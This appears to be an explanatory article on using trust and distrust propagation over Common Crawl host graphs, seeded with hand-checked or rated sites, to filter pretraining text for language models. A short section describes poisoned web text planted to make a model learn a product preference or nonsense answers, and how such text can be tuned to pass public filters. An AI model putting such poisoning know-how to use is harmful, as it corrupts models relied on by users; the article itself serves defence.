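# Propagating trust and distrust through link graphs to filter pretraining data

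## Why links might say which web text to trust

Trust propagation scores websites by the links between them. People check a small number of sites by hand and give the good ones a score, and a program passes that score along hyperlinks to sites nobody has checked. Distrust propagation starts from sites people have judged bad and follows links backwards to the sites that point to them. Search-engine researchers developed both methods in the 2000s to keep spam out of search results. The same scores might help with a newer problem, deciding what web text a language model should learn from.

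### What goes into a pretraining corpus

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Developers now want corpora too large for anyone to write to order, label or read through, and few sources other than web crawls are big enough to supply them.

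Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit, produces the best-known web crawl, having fetched billions of pages since 2008 and made them available for free. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, looked at 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on some filtered version of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that Common Crawl still supplied 76.1% of the model's 5.9 trillion training tokens, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%. Checking only the famous sources by hand would therefore leave almost all of the training data unchecked.

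Common Crawl deliberately leaves the cleaning to others. Its director told Baack that researchers who want to measure hate speech need it left in. The archive also covers far less than the whole web. Each crawl takes in three to five billion addresses, and some large sites block access to most of their pages. The crawler prefers domains that are well connected by links, so link structure has shaped the data before any filtering begins.

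### How pipelines filter now

Developers discard most of the web text they collect. The *Olmo 3* pipeline began with 252.6 billion documents. Hand-written rules cut these to 38.8 billion, removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, about one document in eighty. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut 184.9 billion documents to 6.4 billion, or 3.5%, before they sampled their final set.

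Developers discard much of the 97% of web text they remove because it is repeated, not because it is rubbish. Crawlers fetch the same pages repeatedly, and exact copies alone made up 78% of the *CuraWeb* starting data. The rest of the loss depends heavily on where developers set their thresholds. From the same 39.1 billion documents, the traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion, while the looser set that Li, Zhou and colleagues chose kept 34.2 billion. Neither figure has much to do with whether a page is trustworthy.

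Simple rules drop documents that are too short or too long, have too many symbols, repeat themselves, contain stock spam phrases or are in the wrong language. Deduplication removes exact copies and then near-copies, and the *Olmo 3* pipeline then removes long passages that recur across pages.

The next step is usually a quality classifier, a model that estimates a document's value for training from its text alone. In an influential recipe from *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on about 400,000 documents to tell examples of what they wanted from an equal number of random web documents. In the version that worked best, the wanted examples were sample requests with answers and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The best setting kept only the top-scoring 10% of documents. The score in effect measures how closely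 a new document resembles the wanted examples, and no step checks whether its claims are true.

Blacklists are the main filtering tool that goes beyond the text. The pipeline drops every page from domains listed as spam or adult sites, but the blacklist has no effect on unlisted domains. In *CuraWeb*, the blacklist removed about 5.5% of the documents that reached it. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, reviewed the signals that production pipelines use and found only one other exception to relying on the text, collections that start from links people shared on social networks. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) argue more generally in *Hubs or Fringes* that current pipelines ignore the relationships between documents.

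### Poor text and poisoned text

Filters like these aim to remove poor text that teaches a model little, such as spam, menus, error messages, and garbled or endlessly repeated strings. Crude rules about symbols and repetition catch much of this text because it usually looks poor. But poisoned text may be well written. Someone plants it so that a model trained on it learns something they want it to learn, such as a preference for one company's products or a habit of answering certain questions with nonsense.

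The author of a page controls every word of it. Several of the filtering rule sets and classifiers are public, so someone planting bad text can test a draft against them and rewrite it until it passes. The filters also do little to check whether text is true. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that their model-based filter rejected documents mainly for broken format, such as garbled text and sentence fragments, and seldom for factual errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that people use to feed bad data to AI crawlers and concluded that public pipelines keep documents for their format without checking whether the content is correct. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that planted comments got through standard filters at about the same rate as ordinary ones.

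Some developers do try to score documents for truth. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that rates each document for factual accuracy, coherence, information density and several other traits. Such ratings should catch errors that contradict common knowledge. They seem much less likely to catch a plausible false claim about something obscure, because a model that works from the document alone can check the claim only against what it learned in training.

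### Links and PageRank

Links are attractive because they are evidence from outside the page. Anyone can write a fluent article, but getting a national newspaper to link to it is harder. Using this evidence requires a link graph, in which each node is a page, a host or a domain, and each directed edge is a hyperlink. A host is all the pages that share one full host name, such as en.wikipedia.org.

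The best-known way to turn such a map into scores is PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed at Stanford in the 1990s and which became the first ranking method of Google's search engine. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write it this way:

r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/outlinks(q) + (1 − α)/N

Here r(p) is the score of page p, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, outlinks(q) is the number of pages that q links to, and N is the number of pages in the graph. Each page passes on a fraction of its score, split evenly among the pages it links to. This fraction is the decay factor α, usually 0.85. The remaining 0.15 is divided equally among all pages in the graph. A page's PageRank is the share of time a person would spend on it if they clicked links at random and, about one time in seven, jumped to a random page instead.

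Gyöngyi and colleagues draw a graph of four pages that is small enough to solve by hand. Page 1 links to page 2, page 2 links to page 3, page 3 links to pages 2 and 4, and page 4 links to nothing. With α = 0.85, each page's allowance is 0.15/4 = 0.0375. No page links to page 1, so the allowance is all it gets. Page 2 draws on the whole of page 1's score and half of page 3's, while page 3 draws on the whole of page 2's:

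r(2) = 0.85 × (0.0375 + r(3)/2) + 0.0375

r(3) = 0.85 × r(2) + 0.0375

Substituting for r(3) gives r(2) ≈ 0.134. Then r(3) ≈ 0.151, and r(4) = 0.85 × 0.151/2 + 0.0375 ≈ 0.102. Page 3 has the highest score with a single incoming link, ahead of page 2 with two, because page 2 links only to page 3 and so passes it everything it can. The four scores add up to less than 1 because page 4 passes nothing on. Working versions usually divide such a page's score among all the pages in the graph. With billions of links, a program doesn't solve the equations this way, but starts from equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

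### From PageRank to trust

PageRank does not include any measure of page quality. It gives every page, including spam, the same base score, so someone who makes ten thousand junk pages can raise a target page's score by linking to it from all of them.

Gyöngyi and colleagues built their TrustRank method on a small change to the last term of the formula. The new term divides the whole (1 − α) share among a seed set of sites that people have checked and found good, instead of giving every site an equal allowance of (1 − α)/N. The bored person now jumps only to seed sites, so all the score in the graph starts there. A site's trust score is whatever reaches it through links, plus its allowance if it is a seed. In the four-page graph, if page 2 is the only seed, page 2 overtakes page 3 and page 1 falls to zero. Page 1 may be excellent, but no page links to it, so no trust can reach it.

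The method assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones, a property Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation. They reason that people who make good pages have little cause to link to pages meant to mislead. As an exception, they note that spammers post links on unmoderated message boards, so a good site can link to a bad one without its owner choosing to. Other spammers build what the paper calls a honey pot, a useful resource such as a copy of some Unix documentation, which attracts links from good sites and contains hidden links to spam.

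That argument was about web spam, but Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues (2021) counted links to and from sites that mislead human readers in *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers*. They took 1,059 domains, mostly from public lists of misinformation sites, paired them with 1,059 popular domains that they had verified by hand, and scraped the links from those that still responded. Misinformation domains received 0.62% of the links on the reliable domains' front pages and 17.90% of those on the misinformation domains' front pages. One click deeper, the gap narrowed to 1.03% against 9.27%. The reliable sites were therefore approximately isolated from the misinformation sites. However, the reliable domains came from the top of a traffic ranking, so the count describes how big, established sites link, and small honest sites may be less careful.

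*No Calm in The Storm* (2021) reports that 36 of 167 authentic news sites (22%) linked to at least one site devoted to QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, but a single link was enough for a site to be counted. The average news site linked to 0.8 QAnon sites, and the 167 together had connections to some 320,000 other websites. Since PageRank divides a site's score among all its links, one stray link among thousands passes on very little of that score.

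Bad sites link to good ones fairly often. Spammers link to respected pages to make a honey pot more convincing, or because some ranking schemes reward a page for linking to good sources. Conspiracy theory sites also link to newspapers. *No Calm in The Storm* found that QAnon sites linked to many authentic news outlets. In the deeper scrape by Sehgal and colleagues, 7.31% of the links on misinformation domains went to reliable ones, close to the 9.78% on reliable domains. *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation* (2022), which mapped 7,831 domains, also found that reliable and disinformation domains linked to reliable ones about equally often.

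A site should gain no trust by linking to good sites, so trust must pass only from the linking site to the site it links to. Links to bad sites are more informative about the linking site. If good sites rarely link to bad ones, a site with many such links is probably not good. Distrust propagation relies on this inference.

### Popular, credible and useful for training

Here, a site is popular when many well-linked sites link to it. It is credible when readers can rely on what it states. Its text is useful for training when learning from it improves a model. Each of these properties is called "quality" in some literature, and they are easy to confuse.

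PageRank and other centrality measures score sites by how well connected they are in the link graph. Without seeds or judgements of quality, they measure popularity. Badoni and colleagues ranked hosts by how often they lie on the shortest path between other hosts, and the top three were facebook.com, google.com and youtube.com. Facebook scored about eight times as high as the English Wikipedia. Facebook carries whatever its users post, so its position in the graph doesn't indicate whether a given post is true.

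A page's credibility can also differ from its value as training data. Li, Fang and colleagues tried Wikipedia as the example of good text for their classifier. A language model trained on the resulting selection scored 35.7 on their main set of tasks, against 41.0 when the examples were the mix of sample answers and Reddit explanations, though few people would call Reddit more credible than Wikipedia. They also found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for picking training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe huge clusters of near-identical pages, such as tax-rate calculators for one jurisdiction after another. Each page may be accurate, but a model learns almost nothing new from the thousandth one.

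Popularity is not a proxy for training value either. Li, Fang and colleagues trained a model on the top 20% of documents by PageRank, and it did slightly worse than one trained without that selection. The usual measure of training value is also indirect. Ostendorff uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of usefulness for pretraining, which is itself a proxy for how a trained model scores on benchmarks.

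A trust score estimates credibility with calculations designed to measure popularity. A developer might filter with it to improve training or to protect against planted text, and each goal needs its own test. Researchers have tested scores with hand-checked seeds mainly for detecting web spam, while the experiments that train language models on link-selected text use unseeded scores such as PageRank. Success at detecting spam does not show that the remaining text trains a better model. PageRank did poorly at selecting training text, but a seeded score might perform differently.

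## Building the link graph and giving each document a score

Trust scores can only spread along recorded links, so the first step is to get a link graph. Developers filtering Common Crawl text can download one. According to Common Crawl's *Web Graph Embeddings* (2026), the organisation released its first graph in 2017 and now publishes a new one every month, each built from a three-month window of crawls.

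### From pages to a list of links

A program reads every page in the crawl and extracts its links. It reduces both ends of each link to a host name, so a link from news.example.org/budget to data.example.com/table3 becomes the pair (news.example.org, data.example.com). It deletes repeated pairs and links within a single host, gives every host a number and stores the graph as a list of number pairs. Common Crawl numbers the hosts in the order of their reversed names (org.example.news), which puts hosts from the same domain next to each other and helps the list compress well. In Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026), the host graph takes up 6.3 GiB, which fits on a laptop. A second file of 6.7 GiB holds the same links reversed, which distrust propagation needs.

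The last step computes a score for every host. Common Crawl supplies two scores, PageRank and harmonic centrality. Harmonic centrality adds up 1/distance over all the other hosts, where distance is the number of links on the shortest path. A trust score uses the same links but must be computed separately, starting from the seeds.

Merging repeated links discards how often one site links to another. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, confirmed to a user in *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) that many links from one host to another become a single edge "with no count attached". If a newspaper links to a statistics agency in 5,000 articles and to a casino once, in a sponsored post, the graph has one edge to each, so both get an equal share of the newspaper's trust. With counts, the casino would get one part in 5,001 of their combined share. A stray link is therefore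 diluted only by the number of different hosts a site links to. But a spammer who gets one link onto a good site gains nothing by repeating it there a thousand times.

Dropping self-links stops a host from passing trust back to itself, but it also discards a possible sign of spam. Sebastian Nagel, another Common Crawl engineer, suggested in a code review that the ratio of internal to external links might help detect it.

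Many of the remaining edges aren't recommendations. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes the graphs as including all types of links, including those to images, JavaScript libraries and web fonts. A browser fetches these files automatically when it loads a page. If a seed site links to 20 other sites and loads files from 20 technical hosts, half the trust it passes on goes to the technical hosts. In 2018 Nagel also added about 2.5 million links from robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers that few people open. Common Crawl's metadata files record whether a link came from an ordinary hyperlink or an image, so a developer with more computing power could use them to build a cleaner graph.

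The graphs don't mark "nofollow" links either. Site owners use this label to tell search engines not to count a link, typically in comments and advertisements. Replying to *Suggestion to build backlinks alongh with columnar index* (Bpm Tips, 2022), Nagel said the graphs include no link attributes or anchor text (the words a reader clicks on). A link that a spammer left in a comment section therefore seems to enter the graph as an ordinary edge, even if the site marked it nofollow. This weakens approximate isolation where good sites are most likely to link to bad ones.

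Links in menus and footers are another problem. GitHub user PeterCarragher wrote a program, described in *Computing weighted links for subgraphs of cc-webgraph*, that counts the links among about 1,400 popular domains and sorts them by their place on the page. It classified 90.4% of them as navigation and 9.2% as body text. These percentages are rough because the sorting relies on how a site labels the parts of its pages, and in Nagel's own small test most links ended up as "other". Still, an edge between two news sites may mean only that one company owns both. The count cost about $5 in rented computing, so a developer could afford to check the links of a seed set this way.

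### Pages, hosts or domains

Whether the graph links pages, hosts or registered domains affects how much computing it requires and what information is lost in its scores. A registered domain is the part of an address that an owner pays for, such as example.org.

A page graph gives the most fine-grained scores but takes by far the most resources to build. Meusel, Lehmberg and Bizer (2013), in *Hyperlink Graph of the World Wide Web of 2012 (aggregated by host)*, reduced a crawl of 3.5 billion pages and 128 billion links to 101 million hosts and 2 billion links. Later crawls have far more links, and Nagel put the average at over 500 billion. In a reply to Patel (2020), *page level webgraph? and opening BVgraph files*, Nagel said Common Crawl had never made a page-level graph because the pages in one monthly crawl link to about 50 billion different addresses. A crawl fetches only a few billion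 pages, so the text and outgoing links of most nodes in such a graph would be unknown.

A host graph takes less compute than a page graph and spreads scores more widely. A link to any page counts for the whole host, so an obscure article benefits from links to the front page. But every page on the host gets the same score. A newspaper's investigation gets the same score as the comments under it, although an editor checked only the investigation. Social networks such as Facebook are the extreme case, because all users' posts get the same score. A page graph wouldn't help much with comments, because they usually have the same address as the article. Separating them requires splitting the page's text.

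A domain graph goes further and pools all the hosts under one registered name, so that de.wikipedia.org and en.wikipedia.org share a score. It is smaller still, and harder to fill with fake nodes, because the owner of a domain can create any number of host names for free but must pay for each new domain. However, it can give unrelated people the same score, such as a careful blogger and a spammer who use the same hosting service. In a 2017 release, Common Crawl said it counts foo.blogspot.com as part of blogspot.com. To find where a registered name begins, it uses the public suffix list, a catalogue of endings under which people can register names, but leaves out the section for private hosting services. The host graph scores the blogger and the spammer separately, which is a good reason to use it for training text and to use the domain graph mainly for blacklists that list whole domains.

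### The size of the public graphs

As of early November 2026, the newest graph on the Common Crawl blog covered August to October 2026. The June to August graph had 235.0 million hosts with 3.1 billion links and 119.7 million domains with 2.5 billion links. Earlier releases differ surprisingly in size. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs July, August, and September 2025* (2025) reports more than twice as many hosts as Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs November/December 2025 and January 2026* (2026), but half as many links between them.

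| Crawls | Hosts | Links between hosts | Hosts without outlinks | Domains | Links between domains | Domains without outlinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 628.7 million | 6.9 billion | 90.7% | 184.6 million | 5.4 billion | 75.0% |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 279.4 million | 13.4 billion | 75.6% | 122.3 million | 6.1 billion | 62.6% |
| May–Jul 2026 | 240.4 million | 3.7 billion | 74.1% | 118.0 million | 2.8 billion | 63.2% |

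The number of links between hosts fell by almost three-quarters between January and July 2026, even though each monthly crawl fetched around two billion pages. The web can't have lost links that fast, so most of the drop probably comes from which pages the crawler chose. A developer should therefore set a filter's threshold by rank, such as the lowest tenth of hosts, rather than reuse a raw score from an earlier release.

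A node has no outlinks if Common Crawl never fetched anything from it, if all its links stay inside it, or if it returned only error pages. The first case must be the most common. The February 2026 crawl reached 45.5 million hosts, while the graph that Vaughan announced with it had 288.6 million. Even three crawls of that size without overlap would cover less than half of the nodes. Scores matter only for hosts that the crawler reached, since the others contribute no text to a corpus. If a crawled host links to no other host, trust can reach it but distrust can't, because distrust moves backwards along a host's own outgoing links.

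### Passing the score to the documents

Each document comes with the URL it was fetched from. The program looks up the URL's host in the graph and gives the document that host's score.

Mismatched host names can spoil this step. If a program looks for www.example.com in a graph that lists example.com, it finds nothing and treats a well-linked site as unknown. Common Crawl removed a leading "www." from host names until 2025, and in January 2026 it announced that it would keep the prefix from then on. Its July 2026 release page still describes the old practice, perhaps because someone copied the text from an earlier page, so it is worth checking the list of nodes before matching billions of documents against it.

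Badoni and colleagues did all this for a 2026 training experiment with WebGraphMix, their method for selecting text by centrality. Their host graph had 13.9 million nodes and 439.6 million edges. Common Crawl's recent host graphs have at least 235 million nodes, so this was probably a reduced version without most of the barely linked hosts. They report using fewer than 9 GPU hours (a GPU is the kind of processor that trains language models). One of their two measures took under 3 hours on one GPU and the other under 6 hours on four, so multiplying hours by the number of GPUs gives a total that could be as high as 27. That is a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a model, and a developer needs to do it only once per graph.

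About 5% of their documents came from hosts missing from the graph, and they discarded those documents. Ostendorff lost fewer than 0.3% of hosts, probably in part because the graph covered the same months as the documents and the sample left out hosts with fewer than three documents. A trust filter needs a separate rule for missing hosts. If a program gives them zero, the same score as hosts in the graph that received no trust, it will throw away text because of a gap in the crawl.

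Removing small hosts to save computing has the same effect. Common Crawl found that hosts with at least eight links make up 19% of all hosts but have 97.3% of the links. Leaving out the rest makes sense for studying the graph's structure, but for a training corpus it would leave every small site without a score, including the good ones.

### How much a host score says about one document

A host score is useful for filtering only if pages on the same host resemble each other. The intraclass correlation measures this. It divides the variation in page scores into variation between hosts and variation within them:

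ICC = between-host variance / (between-host variance + within-host variance)

Suppose a classifier scores two pages on each of three hosts. Host A's pages get 9 and 7, host B's 6 and 4, and host C's 3 and 1. The host averages are 8, 5 and 2, which have a variance of 9. The variance inside each host is 2. Averages of two pages vary partly by chance, so subtracting half of the within-host variance gives a between-host variance of 9 − 1 = 8. The intraclass correlation is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, so a page's host is a good guide to its score.

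Suppose the pages instead score 10 and 6 on A, 7 and 3 on B, and 4 and 0 on C. The averages haven't changed, but one of B's pages now scores higher than one of A's, and the variance inside each host is now 8. The between-host variance drops to 9 − 4 = 5, and the intraclass correlation drops to 5/13, or 0.38.

Ostendorff calculated the share of variance in page scores that lies between hosts for ten classifiers on 3.01 million documents from 532,628 hosts, and got values from 0.43 to 0.62, or roughly half. At a value of 0.5, knowing every host's true average would still leave half the variance unexplained and would reduce the typical error in guessing a single page's score by only 29% (1 − √0.5). No host score can do better than that, and a score based on links will do worse unless it tracks the host averages perfectly.

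A developer can also use the intraclass correlation to decide how many pages to read before judging a host. If the correlation is 0.5, one page has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of five pages has a reliability of about 0.83, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of hosts. A few pages per host are therefore enough to check whether link scores agree with what the hosts contain.

These are classifier scores, though, and credibility may behave differently. Some of the difference between hosts comes from language. One classifier, trained on English text, gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English ones close to zero. Accuracy might be more uniform within a host than these scores, because one editor or owner sets the standard for everything on it, but it is surely less uniform on a platform with open posting. Anyone who gets a paragraph onto a trusted host also gets the host's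 score for it, whatever the paragraph says. A host score works best as a first sort, followed by a text classifier to distinguish the pages within each host.

### How quickly the scores go out of date

*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for predicting which sites are credible, includes separate domain graphs built from the October, November and December 2024 crawls. About 80% of domains persisted from each month to the next, but only 57% of links lasted from October to November, and 47% from November to December. Of all the links seen over the three months, 19% appeared in every month.

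Ostendorff, in contrast, found that hosts' centrality ranks changed little over time. Their ranks in a graph from the winter of 2023–24 had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order) with their ranks in graphs from up to about 15 months later.

Much of the monthly turnover probably comes from the crawler. Each crawl samples the web, and a link drops out of the graph if the crawler skips the page it is on, even if the link is still online. A domain stays in the graph as long as the crawler finds any of its pages or enough links to it, so domains last longer than links. Kondrup and colleagues also used one crawl per graph, while Ostendorff used Common Crawl's three-month graphs, which fill some of these gaps.

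Ranks also depend on many links at once, so a host with 10,000 incoming links hardly changes position if links from similar sites replace half of them. But a host with two links can lose both in a month. A comparison of ranks can cover only the hosts that are in both graphs, so sites that appeared or vanished in between don't lower the correlation.

Even with a correlation of 0.85, many hosts can cross a cut-off between the two dates. If the scores followed a bell curve, more than a third of the hosts in the top tenth would have dropped out of it by the later date. Trust scores may well change more than centrality, though neither study measured this. All the trust comes from a limited set of seeds, and a small site may depend on a single path from one of them.

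Recomputing the scores takes little enough compute to do for every new corpus, using a graph from the same months as the crawl. For a corpus drawn from ten years of crawls, one graph a year is probably enough for well-linked hosts, and Common Crawl has more than 50 past graph releases. For small hosts, averaging scores from several consecutive graphs should be safer than using one, since a single missed page can cut them off from the rest of the graph. Spam and phishing sites often disappear before the next graph comes out, so the blacklist needs updating much more often than the links.

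## Choosing seed sites and keeping the lists current

Choosing seed sites takes people weeks, although a program can then compute trust scores for a whole host graph in a few hours. A poor choice of seeds affects every score. Gyöngyi and colleagues described a selection procedure for TrustRank that a developer could still follow. They had a graph of 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista and time to check only one or two thousand of them carefully, so they first had to decide which sites to review.

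### Ranking the candidates

A good seed links to many sites, which link to many others in turn. Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for such sites with inverse PageRank, which is PageRank with every link reversed:

s(p) = α · Σ s(q)/inlinks(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum runs over every page q that p links to, and inlinks(q) is the number of pages that link to q. Each page passes its score back to the pages that link to it, so a page scores well if trust could spread from it to many other pages.

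In the earlier four-page graph, page 1 links to page 2, page 2 to page 3, and page 3 to pages 2 and 4. With α = 0.85, the inverse PageRank scores are 0.151 for page 2, 0.134 for page 3, 0.102 for page 1 and 0.0375 for page 4. Page 1 had the lowest PageRank, but it is a better seed than page 4 because page 4 has no outgoing links to pass trust along.

Inverse PageRank doesn't always find the seed with the widest reach. Trust from page 1 can reach all four pages, but trust from page 2 can't reach page 1. Gyöngyi and colleagues accept this flaw because finding the best set exactly is NP-complete, which in practice means that the time needed grows extremely fast with the size of the graph. The number of ways to choose 178 sites from 31 million has about a thousand digits, while inverse PageRank needed only 20 passes over the links.

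They also point out that wide reach isn't always the goal. A seed with one link passes all the trust it can to one page, while a seed with three links gives each page a third as much. We learn about fewer pages from the first seed, but with more certainty.

The main alternative to inverse PageRank that Gyöngyi and colleagues considered was to pick sites with high PageRank. Popular sites tend to link to other popular sites, so trust from them would cover fewer pages, but those pages are the ones that search users see most. That advantage matters less for training text, since a model learns as much from an obscure host's pages as from a famous one's. Gyöngyi and colleagues compared the two methods only on artificial graphs built to resemble the web, where inverse PageRank did slightly better.

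They used random choice to explain what a seed set is but didn't test it as a way of picking real seeds. It would probably work badly, because about three-quarters of the hosts in Common Crawl's recent graphs have no outgoing links, so most random seeds would pass on no trust.

### From 25,000 candidates to 178 seeds

One advantage of random choice is that spammers can't influence it, whereas anyone can raise a site's inverse PageRank by filling the site with links. In the first ranking, Gyöngyi and colleagues looked at the top 25,000 sites and found that the highest-scoring ones were heavily skewed towards spam. Many were copies of the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites edited by volunteers. Some spammers had duplicated all of it, either to look like a useful hub or to attract links from good sites. These copies had high inverse PageRank because they linked to everything in the original.

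To remove the copies quickly, the team dropped every site that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900 sites. They sampled the discarded sites and found hardly any reputable ones.

One of the authors then reviewed the top 1,250 sites by hand. He had learned to recognise spam by watching search-engine staff at work, and he checked many pages on each site, and the sites they linked to, for signs of intent to deceive search engines. He accepted 178 sites, about one in seven.

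The acceptance rate was so low partly because a site had to be free of spam and also have a clearly identifiable body, such as a government agency, a university or a company, that controlled what it published. Gyöngyi and colleagues reasoned that such sites were less likely to deteriorate soon, so the seed set would last longer. This rule keeps an excellent site run by one enthusiast out of the seed set, although the site can still receive trust through links.

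The Open Directory closed in 2017, so a developer who follows this procedure today needs another source for the rough cut. The strictness may be unnecessary. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011), a survey of the field, reports that under certain conditions a large, automatically selected seed set with a few errors works better than a small clean one. But a single bad seed with many links can do a lot of damage, so it makes sense to check at least the best-connected candidates by hand.

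### Ready-made labels

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, merged six sets of ratings covering 11,520 news domains. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, contributed the largest set, with 8,178 domains. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, contributed 3,216 domains, and the company Ad Fontes Media contributed 283. The other three sets were a compilation of 4,767 domains from lists of problem sites; Iffy, which is an index of 1,388 unreliable sites; and scores that eight professional fact-checkers gave to 60 sites.

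The raters, mostly journalists and fact-checkers, rate a site as bad when it falls short of journalistic standards. Since no source rated every domain, Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings from the existing ones, then combined each domain's ratings into one score between 0 and 1. NewsGuard's terms required them to leave its ratings out of the published score. They also filled in the missing ratings several times and kept the version in which the sources agreed most, so agreement among the filled-in ratings is partly a product of the method.

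A site that is missing from a list can end up with a false label. Iffy lists only unreliable sites, and Lin and colleagues gave the top score to every domain not on it. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com got 1.00 in the Iffy column, although the fact-checkers had given it 0.00.

Common Crawl's graph contains about 10,000 times as many domains as Lin and colleagues scored. The scores cover almost only news sites, leaving out textbooks, forums, shops and most hobby sites. Williams, Carragher and Carley (2024), in *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines*, describe the scored sites as largely English, with some in languages such as Italian, Russian and German.

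Wikipedia's source lists cover a wider range of subjects. Volunteer editors debate whether a site is fit to cite in an encyclopedia and record the outcome, often as reliable, unreliable or no consensus. A site enters these lists only if editors have discussed it often, so a good but obscure site is usually missing. According to Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, the English list covers 685 domains, the French one 183 and an international one 1,403. The French Wikipedia also has a list of 1,136 domains that editors may not link to, which mixes disinformation with spam.

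Science Feedback, a non-profit that organises reviews of scientific claims, merged these with other lists, for a total of 28. They include ratings of 1,244 Czech-language media sites and smaller lists for countries such as Italy, Slovakia, Finland and the Philippines. None of the 28 is devoted to Chinese, Arabic or Hindi sites. Two of them, a ranking of universities with 892 domains and a ranking of research centres with 6,246, would supply good seeds that meet the 2004 rule about identifiable bodies. Science Feedback gave all of these domains the top mark without reviewing each one, so a developer should check them for pages that students or outsiders can edit.

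Phishing and malware feeds are much longer, but the security companies and volunteers who compile them judge a site by its danger to visitors rather than by its text. Phishing pages imitate real sites to steal passwords, and malware sites infect visitors' computers. A phishing page may contain ordinary text copied from a bank, and the domain's owner may also be a victim. Castillo and Davison cite figures showing that 76% of phishing landing pages were on sites that criminals had broken into and 14% were on free hosting services.

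The feeds also miss the most on free hosting. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found that Google Safe Browsing, the list browsers use to warn people about dangerous pages, covered 18.4% of phishing addresses on free hosting services, compared with 74.2% of those on the attackers' own domains.

Kondrup and colleagues combined several of these sources in DomainRel, a set of 662,575 domains labeled reliable or unreliable. About 649,825 of them come from phishing datasets, and nearly half of those are legitimate sites that the datasets include for contrast. The approximate counts below include some domains that appear in more than one source.

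| Source of labels | Unreliable | Reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing datasets | 333,000 | 316,000 |
| Malware feed | 32,000 | 0 |
| Misinformation lists | 2,200 | 2,600 |
| Wikipedia source lists | 1,000 | 2,900 |

Only about 1.3% of the labels therefore concern a site's credibility. Misinformation labels and phishing labels don't substitute for each other. When Kondrup and colleagues trained a classifier on the misinformation labels alone, it got 47.1% of a mixed test set right, which is about chance. Training on the phishing labels alone gave 76.4%, but most of the test set was itself phishing data. A developer should keep the categories apart, using the threat feeds to block pages and the other lists for credibility seeds.

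### How quickly lists go out of date

Ratings of established news sites seem to last for years. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) found in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* that the ratings had been relatively stable since 2022, particularly for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. According to an online summary of the paper, NewsGuard reviewed a source every 249 days on average, but the score changed only about every 570 days.

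New sites are a bigger problem. From 2019 to 2024, NewsGuard's database grew from 2,375 sources to 12,288, and the average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6 because the company kept adding low-scoring sites. A 2019 copy would lack about four-fifths of the later list, including most of the worst sites.

Ratings can also miss older sites. In UMSI CSMR's *Iffy Quotient Whitepaper v2*, a University of Michigan team says that in 2019 it changed its measure of unreliable links on social media because NewsGuard covered sites popular that year better than sites popular in 2016. A corpus built from ten years of crawls has the same problem, because many sites in the early crawls closed before anyone rated them.

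Some listed sites disappear. Williams and colleagues couldn't get data for 193 of the 11,520 domains that Lin and colleagues had scored, and most of the 193 seemed dead or inactive. When Gyöngyi and colleagues drew 1,000 sites to test TrustRank, they couldn't connect to 96 of them, even though half the sample came from the better-ranked sites. Dead seeds still matter in a graph built from old crawls, because the graph still contains their links.

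Threat feeds go out of date within days. *From Attachments to SEO* (2023) cites an average active life of 21 hours for a phishing attack and explains that lists such as Google Safe Browsing drop an address once it is no longer dangerous. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared how quickly different lists picked up the same phishing domains. The list from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, was the fastest. Four others took a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days longer, by which time a typical attack is over. Their average delays were 142 to 258 days, so some domains must have been listed extremely late.

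These feeds protect people who are browsing now. A developer filtering text needs to know whether a site was bad when the crawler visited, possibly years ago. That requires an archive of each feed's past versions, with the dates on which each domain appeared and disappeared.

Feeds also rarely give a reason for removing an entry. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) examined popular lists of malicious internet addresses and found a published rule for adding and removing entries for only one of them. Some hardly ever changed. An entry may disappear because the owner cleaned up the site, the site shut down or the entry expired.

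Removing a site from a blacklist early is risky because attackers return. Castillo and Davison cite a finding that 19% of hacked phishing sites were hacked again within six months. *A Decade of Mal-Activity Reporting* (2019) analysed ten years of blacklist reports, found a small group of hosts that kept returning to malicious activity, and suggested waiting longer before removing an entry.

### A maintenance routine

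Each seed needs a record of its host name, its label, the reason for the label, the reviewer's name, the date of the last review and the period the label covers. Most of the upkeep can then be done on a schedule.

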